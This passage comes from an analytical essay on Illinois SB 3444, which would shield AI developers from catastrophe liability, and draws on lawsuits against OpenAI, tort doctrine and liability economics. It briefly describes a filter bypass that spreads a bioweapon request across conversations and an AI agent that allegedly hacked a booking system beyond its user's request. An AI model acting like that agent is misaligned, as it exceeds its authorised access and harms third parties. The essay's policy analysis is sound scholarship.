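The lawsuits closest to the commuter's case concern a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The shooter killed eight people, six of them at a school. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already banned the shooter's ChatGPT account over concerning use, but the shooter opened a second one. Victims and families sued in California, arguing that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report the chats to the police. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports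 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The province also sued in September, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026).

In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. If it succeeds, Canadian judges may decide whether the company had a duty to report the shooter, and American courts will get little guidance from the case.

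A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University raises the duty question more directly. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. An Illinois court following Iseberg would take the second argument seriously. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, has a better argument in her allegation that ChatGPT helped the shooter plan it, because the allegation concerns what OpenAI's product did. She has also had to answer a free-speech defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed a separate suit in August, according to Cross's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

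The commuter would probably face the free-speech defense too, and perhaps one based on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Section 230 fits this case poorly because the model wrote the answers itself. The First Amendment defense is harder to predict because an answer about chemistry is information, which may count as protected speech. That defense is weaker against a claim about the filter's design.

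Suicide and self-harm account for many of the other cases. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. One concerns the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing the plaintiffs, filed it in October with two other negligence suits. On December 1, the families were still fighting over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*. In these cases, no third party committed a crime that led to the injury, but the plaintiffs must prove that the conversations caused a death that may have had several causes.

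Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In an earlier case brought by Florida, a federal judge sent the state's consumer-protection claims back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling decided only which court would hear the case.

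As of early December 2026, no suit against OpenAI over shootings or self-harm appears to have produced a decisive ruling on duty, product status or causation, so Wired's description is still accurate for a catastrophe. Woodside also has a point, because companies respond to the risk of losing, and dozens of plaintiffs have found legal grounds to sue. But the results so far don't support a word as strong as "powerful".

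### What would have survived the bill

SB 3444 would have ended the commuter's negligence claim and both kinds of strict liability claim if the developer had met the bill's conditions. The commuter could then have won only by proving intent or recklessness. In practice, that would have meant proving recklessness, because a developer is unlikely to have intended a nerve-gas attack, and Lior told Munis that it would be very hard to prove that a company did something intentionally when AI was involved.

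Illinois law defines recklessness in more than one way. The state's criminal code requires both conscious disregard of the risk and a gross departure from reasonable care. Civil courts usually speak of "willful and wanton" conduct, which the standard jury instruction defines as intent to harm or "utter indifference to or conscious disregard for" the safety of others. The Illinois Supreme Court said in Ziarko v. Soo Line Railroad (1994) that such conduct can range from slightly worse than negligence to slightly short of intentional harm.

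An older definition, from Schneiderman v. Interstate Transit Lines (1946), could help victims more. The court held that reckless disregard for others' safety can include failing, through recklessness or carelessness, to discover a danger that ordinary care would have revealed. If a court read SB 3444 that way, much of the difference between negligence and recklessness would disappear. A court would probably not do so, because the legislature chose the word "recklessly" and a liability shield that developers lost whenever they were careless would protect almost none of them.

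The difference shows up in what the developer's staff knew about the filter:

| What happened before release | Negligent? | Reckless? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought to test the filter in other languages | Probably | Probably not |
| Managers canceled the tests because they feared a delay | Yes | Arguable, and stronger if they suspected a problem |
| A tester reported that the filter failed in Portuguese, and managers released the model without fixing it | Yes | Probably |

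The commuter would have trouble finding out which of these happened. Illinois courts require a complaint to state specific facts, not just assert that the defendant was reckless, but plaintiffs normally can't see a company's internal documents until a judge has let the case proceed. A victim with a good recklessness case might therefore lose it because no leak or whistleblower had revealed the facts needed for the complaint.

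The Tumbler Ridge suits allege facts that, if proved, might be enough to argue recklessness. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to tell the police about chats that staff had flagged as dangerous, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Survivors allege that the company made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports. OpenAI could reply that its leaders considered the danger and honestly judged it to be lower. Even if the plaintiffs proved recklessness, they would still need to establish the other elements of the claim, including a duty.

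### Whether the shield would have survived in court

The Illinois Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down laws that limit what injured people can recover. In Best v. Taylor Machine Works (1997), it rejected a $500,000 cap on damages for pain, suffering and other noneconomic harm. In Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital (2010), it rejected similar caps in medical malpractice cases. A developer relying on SB 3444's shield would have had reason to worry about these decisions, but nobody quoted in the main coverage of the bill appears to have raised either one.

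Both decisions relied on the separation of powers. Judges have the power to reduce an excessive verdict after looking at the evidence in a case, and the court held that legislators had taken over that power by reducing verdicts in advance. This argument is weak against SB 3444 because the bill would have removed liability altogether, leaving no verdict to reduce, and because legislatures can generally change or abolish common-law claims.

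In Best, the court also relied on the Illinois constitution's ban on special legislation, which stops legislators from arbitrarily favoring a select group. The court objected that the cap denied full compensation to the most badly injured people while leaving others unaffected. Similarly, SB 3444's casualty threshold took claims away only from victims of the largest disasters. The bill also favored a handful of companies and gave the victims nothing in return. In 1976, in Wright v. Central Du Page Hospital, the court struck down an earlier malpractice cap partly because lower costs for the public did not benefit the seriously injured patients who bore the loss.

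The state would have had a respectable defense, because courts usually uphold an economic classification if it has any rational basis, and legislators could say they were encouraging developers to publish safety plans. Other Illinois laws also excuse ordinary negligence, including one for doctors who give free emergency care. In Bilyk v. Chicago Transit Authority (1988), the court upheld a statute that shielded the transit agency from liability for failing to protect riders from criminals, though the agency was a public body rather than a private company.

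A court would probably have upheld the shield, but the special-legislation argument against it was strong enough to make that uncertain. Nobody could have known whether it would survive until a catastrophe victim challenged the law, perhaps years after developers began to rely on it.

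## How a shield would change developers' spending on safety

Developers make most of the decisions that could prevent a catastrophe long before one happens, when they choose how many testers to hire, how long to hold back a launch and which safeguards to pay for. Gabriel Weil told Politico that companies need the threat of liability to give them an "incentive to worry about those risks", according to PPC Land. If Weil is right, SB 3444 would have made some catastrophes more likely, as well as leaving victims without compensation.

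### What a safeguard is worth to the company that pays for it

The standard way to test that claim comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. The paper models a party that can lower the probability of an accident by taking more care. If care costs x, the probability of an accident is p(x), and an accident costs its victims L, then the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. At that level, another dollar of care would prevent exactly a dollar of expected harm. The party, however, counts only what it spends on care and the damages it expects to pay. Without liability, it expects to pay no damages, so it has no financial reason to take care.

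Suppose a developer could spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected harm falls from $100 million a year to $50 million. The safeguard is therefore worth $50 million a year to society, and the developer ought to buy it.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the disaster whether or not it was careful, so the safeguard reduces its expected damages by the same $50 million. The safeguard costs $20 million, so the developer buys it.

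A negligence rule gives the developer an even stronger reason to buy the safeguard. A reasonable developer would buy a safeguard worth two and a half times its cost, so a court should find a developer negligent for going without it. A developer without the safeguard expects to pay $100 million a year. One that buys it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so the safeguard saves it the full $100 million.

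Under SB 3444, a developer that met the publishing conditions and was not reckless would owe no damages whether or not it had the safeguard, so spending the $20 million would not reduce its liability.

The shield has an exception for recklessness. A jury might well find managers reckless if they knew these figures and still refused to spend the money, but a developer that never estimated the risk would probably keep the shield. If a $2 million study would reveal the 1 percent risk, negligence law gives the developer a good reason to commission it, because ignorance would be no defense. Under SB 3444, the study might mainly produce evidence against the developer. The bill's publishing conditions would have encouraged such studies only slightly, because developers could choose their own tests.

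Negligence law would also work less well in court than it does in this example. The commuter injured in the nerve-gas attack had about a 24 percent chance of proving a claim. At those odds, the developer without the safeguard would expect to pay $24 million a year instead of $100 million. The $20 million safeguard would still save the developer money, but a $30 million one would not, even though it would also benefit society.

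### When the developer cannot pay in full

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could owe more than it has. Shavell gives the example of a party with $30,000 in assets, which will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one because it can't lose more than it has. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can ignore losses above $100 million.

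If the AI developer has only $3 billion that victims could reach, its expected payment under strict liability is $30 million a year without the safeguard and $15 million with it. The safeguard costs $20 million and saves only $15 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. Under negligence, buying the safeguard cuts the expected payment from $30 million to nothing, so the developer still buys it. This safeguard makes financial sense under strict liability only if the developer has at least $4 billion to lose, but $2 billion is enough under negligence. Shavell proves a version of this result for accidents in general. A company that is somewhat too poor to pay in full may still take proper care under a negligence rule, because proper care removes its liability completely.

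That advantage depends on the model ignoring factual cause, so that a careless party pays for every accident, even one that the missing safeguard would not have prevented. This safeguard would prevent half of the disasters. If courts could always tell which disasters it would have prevented, the careless developer would expect to pay only $15 million a year, and negligence would fail just as strict liability does. If courts could never tell, victims could show only a 50 percent chance that the safeguard would have helped, just short of what they must prove, and would recover nothing.

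In Shavell's model, care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that if care costs money, the ranking reverses and companies take more care under strict liability. Money a company has spent on safety cannot go to victims, so care is slightly cheaper for a company that a disaster would bankrupt anyway. In the $3 billion example, the discount is only about $100,000 a year, far too little to change the developer's decision.

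The largest developers could probably pay for a $10 billion disaster. In *Who takes responsibility for AI?*, De Vynck reported for the Washington Post in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning trillion-dollar initial public offerings. A company worth that much would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm, only in a far larger disaster. If an engineered pandemic did $5 trillion of harm, for example, the company could ignore at least four fifths of the damage when deciding how much to spend on safety. Smaller developers would run out of money in much smaller disasters, and SB 3444 would have covered more of these developers as training costs fell. Requiring developers to carry insurance might help, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules tend to improve safety only when insurers can observe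 how careful a company is.

### What a disaster would cost the developer anyway

So far, damages have been the developer's only loss. In practice, a company whose model helped to kill hundreds of people would also lose customers, staff and investors. Suppose a disaster would reduce the company's value by $5 billion. The developer then expects to lose $50 million a year without the safeguard and $25 million with it. Because the safeguard costs $20 million and reduces the expected loss by $25 million, the developer buys it even with the shield.

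The table shows how much the $20 million safeguard would save the developer each year, on Shavell's assumption that a careless developer pays for every disaster.

| Rule | Developer can pay all $10 billion | Developer can pay only $3 billion | Developer can pay all $10 billion and also loses $5 billion of its own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 million | $15 million | $75 million |
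| Negligence | $100 million | $30 million | $125 million |
| SB 3444's shield | Nothing | Nothing | $25 million |

This is a serious reply to Weil. $5 billion is half a percent of a trillion-dollar company's value, and its share price could easily fall by more than that after a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have had strong reasons to prevent disasters under SB 3444, whatever the courts did.

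However, this incentive depends on how much the company would lose, which may have little to do with its victims' losses. A $40 million safeguard that halved the same risk would still be worth its price to society, but a shielded developer with $5 billion at stake would turn it down. The incentive also depends on the public learning which company was responsible, and lawsuits are one of the main ways people find out. Rival developers would also suffer some of the damage to reputation, and a company has no financial reason to protect them.

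SB 3444 would also have left developers liable for smaller accidents, which would sometimes have been enough to make them pay for safeguards. If the $20 million safeguard also cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 5 percent to 2 percent, a careless developer would face $25 million a year in expected damages for those accidents. It would buy the safeguard to avoid those damages, and the public would also get protection against the larger disaster. Liability for smaller accidents encourages general precautions, such as limiting what an AI agent can do without approval. It gives developers less reason to fund a team that screens for bioweapons, because most of the harm that team prevents could be above the bill's threshold.

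### The hundredth casualty

Under SB 3444, a developer's liability would have risen with the number of casualties up to 99 and then fallen to nothing. For example, if a developer carelessly contributed to a bioweapon attack with average damages of $10 million per casualty, it could owe $990 million for 99 casualties. If one more person were seriously injured, it would owe the victims nothing.

The threshold could also discourage safeguards that make disasters smaller. A developer might consider paying $5 million a year for a system that cuts off a suspicious account within an hour instead of a week. In an attack, the system would reduce casualties from 300 to 80. If the developer had been careless in some other way that helped the attacker, it would owe about $800 million with the system installed and nothing without it, because the shield would apply to 300 casualties but not to 80.

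Hardly any company would deliberately let an attack grow to escape liability, and managers who did would lose the shield for acting intentionally or recklessly. But a decision to save money on account monitoring, made two years before the attack, might leave no evidence of intent or recklessness. Legislators could have avoided the problem by capping damages instead of abolishing them. With a cap of $1 billion, for example, a developer would never owe less because more people were hurt.

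### Whether regulators could do the job instead

Another reply to Weil is that regulation can make developers careful without lawsuits. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

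One reason to prefer liability to regulation for frontier AI, which Weil gave to De Vynck, is that the people who understand the dangers best work inside the companies. A regulator would struggle to list the right safeguards for a model that nobody has built yet, but a developer that has to pay for disasters can work out which safeguards are worth the money. Liability is probably also cheaper to run, since courts have little to do unless harm occurs, while a regulator needs staff every year.

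Companies can pay only so much in damages, which strengthens the case for regulation, at least for the very largest disasters. Weil told De Vynck that if designers bear the risk, "they'll have all the incentives they need", but the $3 billion developer lacked enough incentive, at least under strict liability. A developer's chance of escaping a lawsuit is harder to judge. Victims may never learn which model an attacker used, but Anat Lior told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that courts do not always need to see inside an AI system to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer that something was wrong with it.

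Shavell thought that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment generally need direct regulation. But *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together. Regulators lack information, and companies may escape suit or be unable to pay, so each system prevents some harm that the other would not.

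A later Illinois measure, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. One could reasonably argue that developers with these duties need less pressure from lawsuits, but that does little to justify SB 3444, which imposed no such duties. Penalties for breaching the duties would also need to be large to replace damages. The maximum penalty in the rival bill SB 3312 is $1 million per violation, which on its own would not persuade a developer to buy a $20 million safeguard.

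### What a developer can know about its users

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, doubts that developers can foresee much of the misuse. De Vynck quotes him as saying on a Politico podcast in May that the developer is not "in a position to know exactly how their product is being used". The source appears to be the May 1 episode of POLITICO's *Playbook Deep Dive*, *Can AI solve the problems it creates?* (2026). Sacks compared AI companies to Microsoft, which is not liable when a money launderer uses an Excel spreadsheet.

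The comparison is fair for some kinds of misuse. Microsoft could hardly stop people from laundering money in Excel without also stopping them from keeping accounts, and Excel gives a launderer little that a paper ledger wouldn't. But a court hearing a negligence claim would consider those facts and probably rule for Microsoft. Sacks's argument is a good reason for careful developers to win such cases, as they already can under negligence law, but not for careless ones to win too.

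Developers also often know more than Microsoft does. A company that runs its own chatbot can check conversations for signs of danger, and OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account before the attack. A company that lets people download its model cannot monitor them afterward, but it can test the model before release. According to De Vynck, AI companies reply that persistent users can trick even a well-tested model. That is true, and it is why negligence law requires only reasonable care.

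Sacks's argument is weakest when a model causes harm that no one asked for. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an AI agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. If an agent had hacked a power grid in the same way, SB 3444 would probably have shielded its developer, even though no criminal customer had deceived anyone.

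By September, Sacks was citing liability as a reason not to regulate AI companies. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) says Sacks argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and told them to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. The Chinese-language report *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that in an interview the next day, he called keeping products safe a basic obligation and said companies should not demand a liability exemption in return. A supporter of SB 3444 therefore could not fairly cite Sacks in favor of exempting companies that publish safety plans, though Sacks may still think that developers should not pay for what criminals do with their products.

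### When liability keeps useful products off the market

De Vynck reports that technology lobbyists argue strict liability would make it hard or impossible for American companies to innovate and would hold the country back in its race with China. The basic argument is sound, though the lobbyists have an obvious interest in making it.

A model for medical research might earn its developer $60 million a year and give patients another $500 million in benefits that the developer cannot charge for. If the model still had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, even with every reasonable safeguard, the expected cost would be $100 million a year. Society would gain $460 million a year on average from the model, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $40 million a year and so would not release it.

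Under negligence, the same developer would take reasonable care, owe nothing and release the model. But negligence can also lead a developer to release a model that does more harm than good. If patients got no benefit beyond what they paid for, the model would produce $60 million in value and $100 million in expected harm, and a careful developer would still release it. Shavell notes that negligence makes companies careful but doesn't make them consider whether to do the dangerous thing at all.

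The lobbyists are therefore arguing mainly against strict liability, but Illinois developers probably face negligence claims instead. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. He expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

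A negligence rule can still discourage useful products if courts make mistakes. Without a settled standard for testing, a jury that has just heard from bereaved families may decide that a careful developer should have done more. In the medical example, a 10 percent chance of such a mistake would cost the developer $10 million a year. That is not enough to stop the release, but a less profitable product might never be released. A cautious developer might also add unnecessary tests.

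The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer use a formal model to show how this worry can justify blocking some lawsuits. In their model, both courts and regulators make errors when they judge a company's precautions. Replacing litigation with regulation can be efficient when an activity's benefits to society exceed the expected harm from companies taking too few precautions. A supporter of SB 3444 could argue that AI is such an activity. But in the model a regulator judges the company's precautions, whereas SB 3444 left that judgment to the developer.

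Europe may soon provide evidence on whether strict liability delays useful products. From December 9, 2026, EU rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, according to Constantin. Developers sell much the same models in Europe and the United States, so if strict liability does cause delays, launches should start to come later in Europe. The EU's other AI rules could also delay launches there.

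### Evidence from factories and small aircraft

Courts and legislatures sometimes change liability rules for one group of companies but not another, which lets economists compare the two. The closest parallel to a liability shield comes from industrial pollution.

In United States v. Bestfoods (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up pollution by its subsidiary. The ruling mattered most where lower courts had previously given parents weaker protection. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2024) compared subsidiaries in those places with subsidiaries elsewhere, before and after the decision. The published version (Akey and Appel, 2021) found that stronger protection led to a 5 to 9 percent increase in toxic emissions. The evidence suggested that factories were investing less in technology to reduce pollution, as Shavell's theory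 predicts, rather than producing more.

Investors apparently valued the protection too. In their 2018 draft, Akey and Appel found that the decision was associated with abnormal stock returns of more than 1 percent for the parent companies it affected most.

Unlike a shield, a 2008 court decision made it harder for some companies to escape certain environmental liabilities, in this case through bankruptcy, so their creditors stood to lose money. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that companies that were close to bankruptcy and released the chemicals covered by the ruling then paid more for loans and polluted less. This suggests that lenders may press a company to be careful if its liabilities threaten their money.

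Both studies support Weil, though protecting parent companies had only a modest effect. The subsidiaries remained liable after Bestfoods, and environmental regulators could still punish them. SB 3444 might have had a larger effect, because it would have removed more of the developer's liability without adding a regulator. But developers' fear for their reputations might have made the effect smaller, since a developer that contributed to a mass-casualty attack would be in the news for months, while a factory that pollutes a little more each year may attract no attention. The 5 to 9 percent figure is therefore good evidence of the direction of the bill's effect, but it can't be used to estimate the size reliably.

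Research on small aircraft offers stronger support for a shield. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 exempted manufacturers from product liability claims once a small plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used that age limit to study how liability affected accidents. The end of manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident, according to Tabarrok's blog post about the study, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Helland and Tabarrok attribute the fall to pilots and owners taking more care when they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay.

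The manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them. Tabarrok presents that as an advantage because it isolates the behavior of the people using the planes, but it also means the study does not show that manufacturers build safer products when nobody can sue them. The commuters in the nerve-gas attack had no comparable way to protect themselves. The study is more relevant to businesses that deploy AI. Under SB 3444, the chemical company that rented a model to run its plant would have stayed liable, and might have supervised the model more closely if it knew the developer would not share the cost.

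*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found that liability could make flying more dangerous. Plane manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews estimate that this increase reduced sales of new planes by 90 percent, so pilots kept flying old ones. The aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which had higher accident rates.

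Sales fell from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to 928 in 1994, but liability was probably not the only reason. The early 1980s also brought a recession and very high interest rates, which raised the cost of financing a plane. The mechanism could still apply to AI. If liability delayed a safer model, customers might keep using an older one or download a free model with fewer safeguards. But the study concerns strict liability, so it is better evidence against replacing negligence with strict liability than for replacing negligence with a shield.

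### Why rare disasters are harder to study

Emissions and plane crashes happen often enough for economists to count them, but a developer with a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. The $20 million safeguard would raise that chance to about 95 percent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the company had been careful. Even with five identical developers, the expected number of disasters over the decade would be only 0.5 without the safeguard and 0.25 with it.

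The rarity of disasters could weaken liability's effect on safety spending as well as the evidence about it. A factory manager who cuts spending on pollution control may see the consequences within a year. An AI executive who expects to leave after four years has about a 4 percent chance of seeing the disaster even if the company skips the safeguard, and may already have collected several bonuses. Executive pay seems to matter in the pollution data too, since *The Limits of Limited Liability* found that differences in the effect between firms were related to executive compensation and the risk of insolvency. An executive whose pay rises with profits but cannot fall below zero has a reason to gamble on the disaster not happening, even if the company could pay every victim in full.

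The threat of a very large judgment can still influence people who have never seen one. Lawyers, lenders and directors who read about another company's disaster may insist on precautions that an executive would rather skip. But the studies of pollution and aircraft cannot measure how strong that effect would be for a disaster no AI developer has yet had. Legislators could learn more from failures that occur every month, such as agents breaking into systems they were told to avoid, or users getting past a weapons filter. If those failures became more common at companies that had gained legal protection, legislators would have a warning before the first catastrophe.

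## Whether published safety plans should earn legal protection

A supporter of SB 3444 could concede that a liability shield weakens deterrence and still defend the bill as a trade of disclosure for protection. The value of that trade depends on whether developers would have published anyway and how careless they could be while still meeting the conditions.

### The case for the bargain

The best argument for a safe harbor is that nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Ohio had a similar problem with data security. Curtiss (2026), in *Carrot Beats Stick*, traces the state's 2018 safe harbor to a 2012 data breach at Nationwide that exposed millions of records and led to five years of investigations. During the settlement talks, nobody could say what counted as reasonable security. Mike DeWine, then Ohio's attorney general, brought in private experts to decide which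 practices companies should follow and how to get them to do so, and the experts proposed legal protection as the reward. With a recognized framework, a company can find out whether it has done enough before a disaster, rather than when a jury decides years later.

Safe harbors may also make developers more candid. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* pointed out in September 2025 that published safety policies create a public record, which judges and juries could use to decide what reasonable care requires. If a developer promises to investigate every reported flaw within ten days and an investigation takes three months, a victim's lawyer can quote that promise. The developer's lawyers would probably prefer a vaguer promise, such as to investigate "promptly". A safe harbor makes specific promises less risky, because a careless lapse need not lead to damages.

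SB 3444 would have solved only part of this problem. It left developers liable for recklessness, so they would have had most reason to fear internal documents showing that managers knew about a serious risk. Staff might have become more candid in public plans but more guarded in emails. Utah's data-security law is better on this point. Under the Utah Code (2021), a company loses its protection if it had actual notice of a threat and failed to act in time, but a risk assessment done to improve security does not count as notice. A company can therefore look for flaws without creating evidence against itself, but it might also label all its bad news a risk assessment and fix nothing.

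OpenAI argued that SB 3444's approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. The bill could reduce that risk only if it made developers do something new. The point about access is weak because negligence law already lets a careful developer release a useful model.

In 2024, a bill like SB 3444 could have led more developers to publish safety policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told California's governor in a letter that August that some companies still had no safety policy and that others had been vague about theirs (Anthropic, 2024). But 16 companies had already promised that May to publish such policies, and by the time Cunningham filed SB 3444, California required the most advanced developers to publish them without offering protection from liability in return. The Illinois bill might still have persuaded a newer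 developer not covered by California's law to publish a policy, but that is a much smaller benefit than OpenAI claimed.

### How careless a protected developer could be

Weil complained that SB 3444 set a "very weak requirement" for near-total protection. Some invented numbers make this complaint easier to assess. Suppose victims sue 100 developers that all met a safe harbor's conditions, and juries misjudge the developer's care in 10 percent of cases.

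Suppose 100 developers qualify for the shield and are sued, and juries would decide 90% of the cases correctly. If the conditions for the shield are demanding, perhaps 90 of the developers were careful and 10 were careless. The shield would then spare nine careful developers from wrongful blame and let off nine careless ones whom juries would have rightly blamed. If the conditions are so weak that 50 of the developers were careless, the shield would spare only five careful developers and let off 45 careless ones. SB 3444 is closer to the second case, because each developer would have written its own standard and no outsider would have checked it.

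Legislators can make the conditions harder to meet, for example by requiring companies to follow outside standards. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* lists such frameworks, including ones from NIST and the Center for Internet Security, and gives companies a year to adopt each revision. Copying this for frontier AI would be difficult because experts still disagree about which precautions work, and a year is long relative to a model's lifespan.

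Iowa ties its data-breach defense to spending. Curtiss explains that a company's security program is large enough if it costs at least as much as the company's "maximum probable loss", the possible damage multiplied by its probability. Under this rule, an AI developer with a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster would have to spend $100 million a year. If the developer put the chance at 0.01 percent, $1 million would be enough. Curtiss worries that hospitals could exploit uncertain data this way, and the data on AI catastrophes are far worse.

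Munis objected that SB 3444 had no measure to enforce its safety-plan requirement. A defender could reply that no separate measure is needed, because a developer that breaks the conditions loses the liability shield. But that would happen only after a catastrophe, and only if somebody discovered the breach. Negligence law also applies only after harm has occurred, but a jury at least considers whether the precautions were adequate.

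Anthropic's statement to Munis called for both transparency and accountability. Amodei had given the reasoning in a 2024 letter. If the law required only disclosure, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so he also wanted "harder incentives", such as stronger liability for catastrophes. Under SB 3444, a developer with a weak plan would still have faced only public disapproval for it, and would have gained a liability shield instead of facing stronger liability.

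### The 2024 fight over SB 1047

Amodei was writing about SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt a safety and security protocol. In the version before legislators in July 2024, developers had to test enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and the state could sue them before any harm occurred.

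Anthropic (2024) told legislators that month that it would support the bill only if they changed it. It objected that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough for the state to prescribe them. The company had spent months drafting its own safety policy, yet found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product launch. It proposed requiring developers to publish a safety protocol but letting them decide what to put in it. If a catastrophe followed, the quality of the protocol would be a factor in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose protocol fell short of best practice would share liability if the shortfall had materially contributed to the disaster, even if someone else carried out the attack.

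Anthropic agreed that courts should not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, and Sacks later made a similar argument about Excel. But Anthropic argued that an AI developer can, at least in principle, train its product to refuse to help.

Legislators took up the idea. A later text of *SB 1047* listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive" when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

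- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks

The list applied to the bill's own duty of care, which the attorney general could enforce, and the bill left people's other legal rights in place. It also required an annual audit by a third party with access to unredacted documents.

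Illinois SB 3444 would have protected a developer with a poor "safety and security protocol" as much as one with a good protocol, as long as the document covered the required topics. California's SB 1047 used the same phrase, but under that bill a poor protocol would have counted against the developer in court.

On August 21, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. One benefit he listed was that the bill tied liability to the quality of the protocol. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter sent the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that frontier models should be left to the federal government and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Kwon did not mention liability, so the letter is not evidence that OpenAI already wanted a shield from it.

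Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it focused on the most expensive models. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the liability provision, and legislators removed mandatory third-party audits shortly before the final votes. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53, praising it for using disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". By the standard in Amodei's letter, SB 53 lacked some of the harder incentives, but it left in place those that tort law already provided.

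### One ignored warning under different laws

Suppose a developer publishes a sound plan, follows it carefully and releases a model in March. In the plan, the developer promises to test any credible report of a flaw within ten days. In June, an outside researcher emails to say that the model's bioweapon filter fails if a user spreads a request over several conversations. An employee assumes the researcher is exaggerating and closes the report without testing it, though engineers already have a fix that would take a week to install. In September, an attacker uses the same method and injures 300 people.

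The table assumes that the victims can prove the fix would have stopped the attack, and it applies the data-security laws as if they covered AI.

| Design | What the developer gets | Could the victims still win? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | No special protection | Probably |
| SB 3444 | A shield, unless it was reckless or acted intentionally | Probably not |
| SB 813 as introduced | An affirmative defense while the model is certified, unless the misconduct was intentional | Almost certainly not |
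| SB 813 as amended in 2025 | A rebuttable presumption of due care while the model is certified | Probably |
| Ohio's law | An affirmative defense if it complied with its own program | Probably |
| Utah's law | An affirmative defense, unless it ignored actual notice of the threat | Probably |
| Connecticut's law | Protection from punitive damages only | Probably |
| SB 1047 | Its plan counts as evidence | Probably |

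Under SB 3444, the developer would have kept its protection from liability despite breaking the ten-day promise, because the model was already on the market. The victims would have had to prove recklessness, which is difficult when the employee who read the warning did not believe it.

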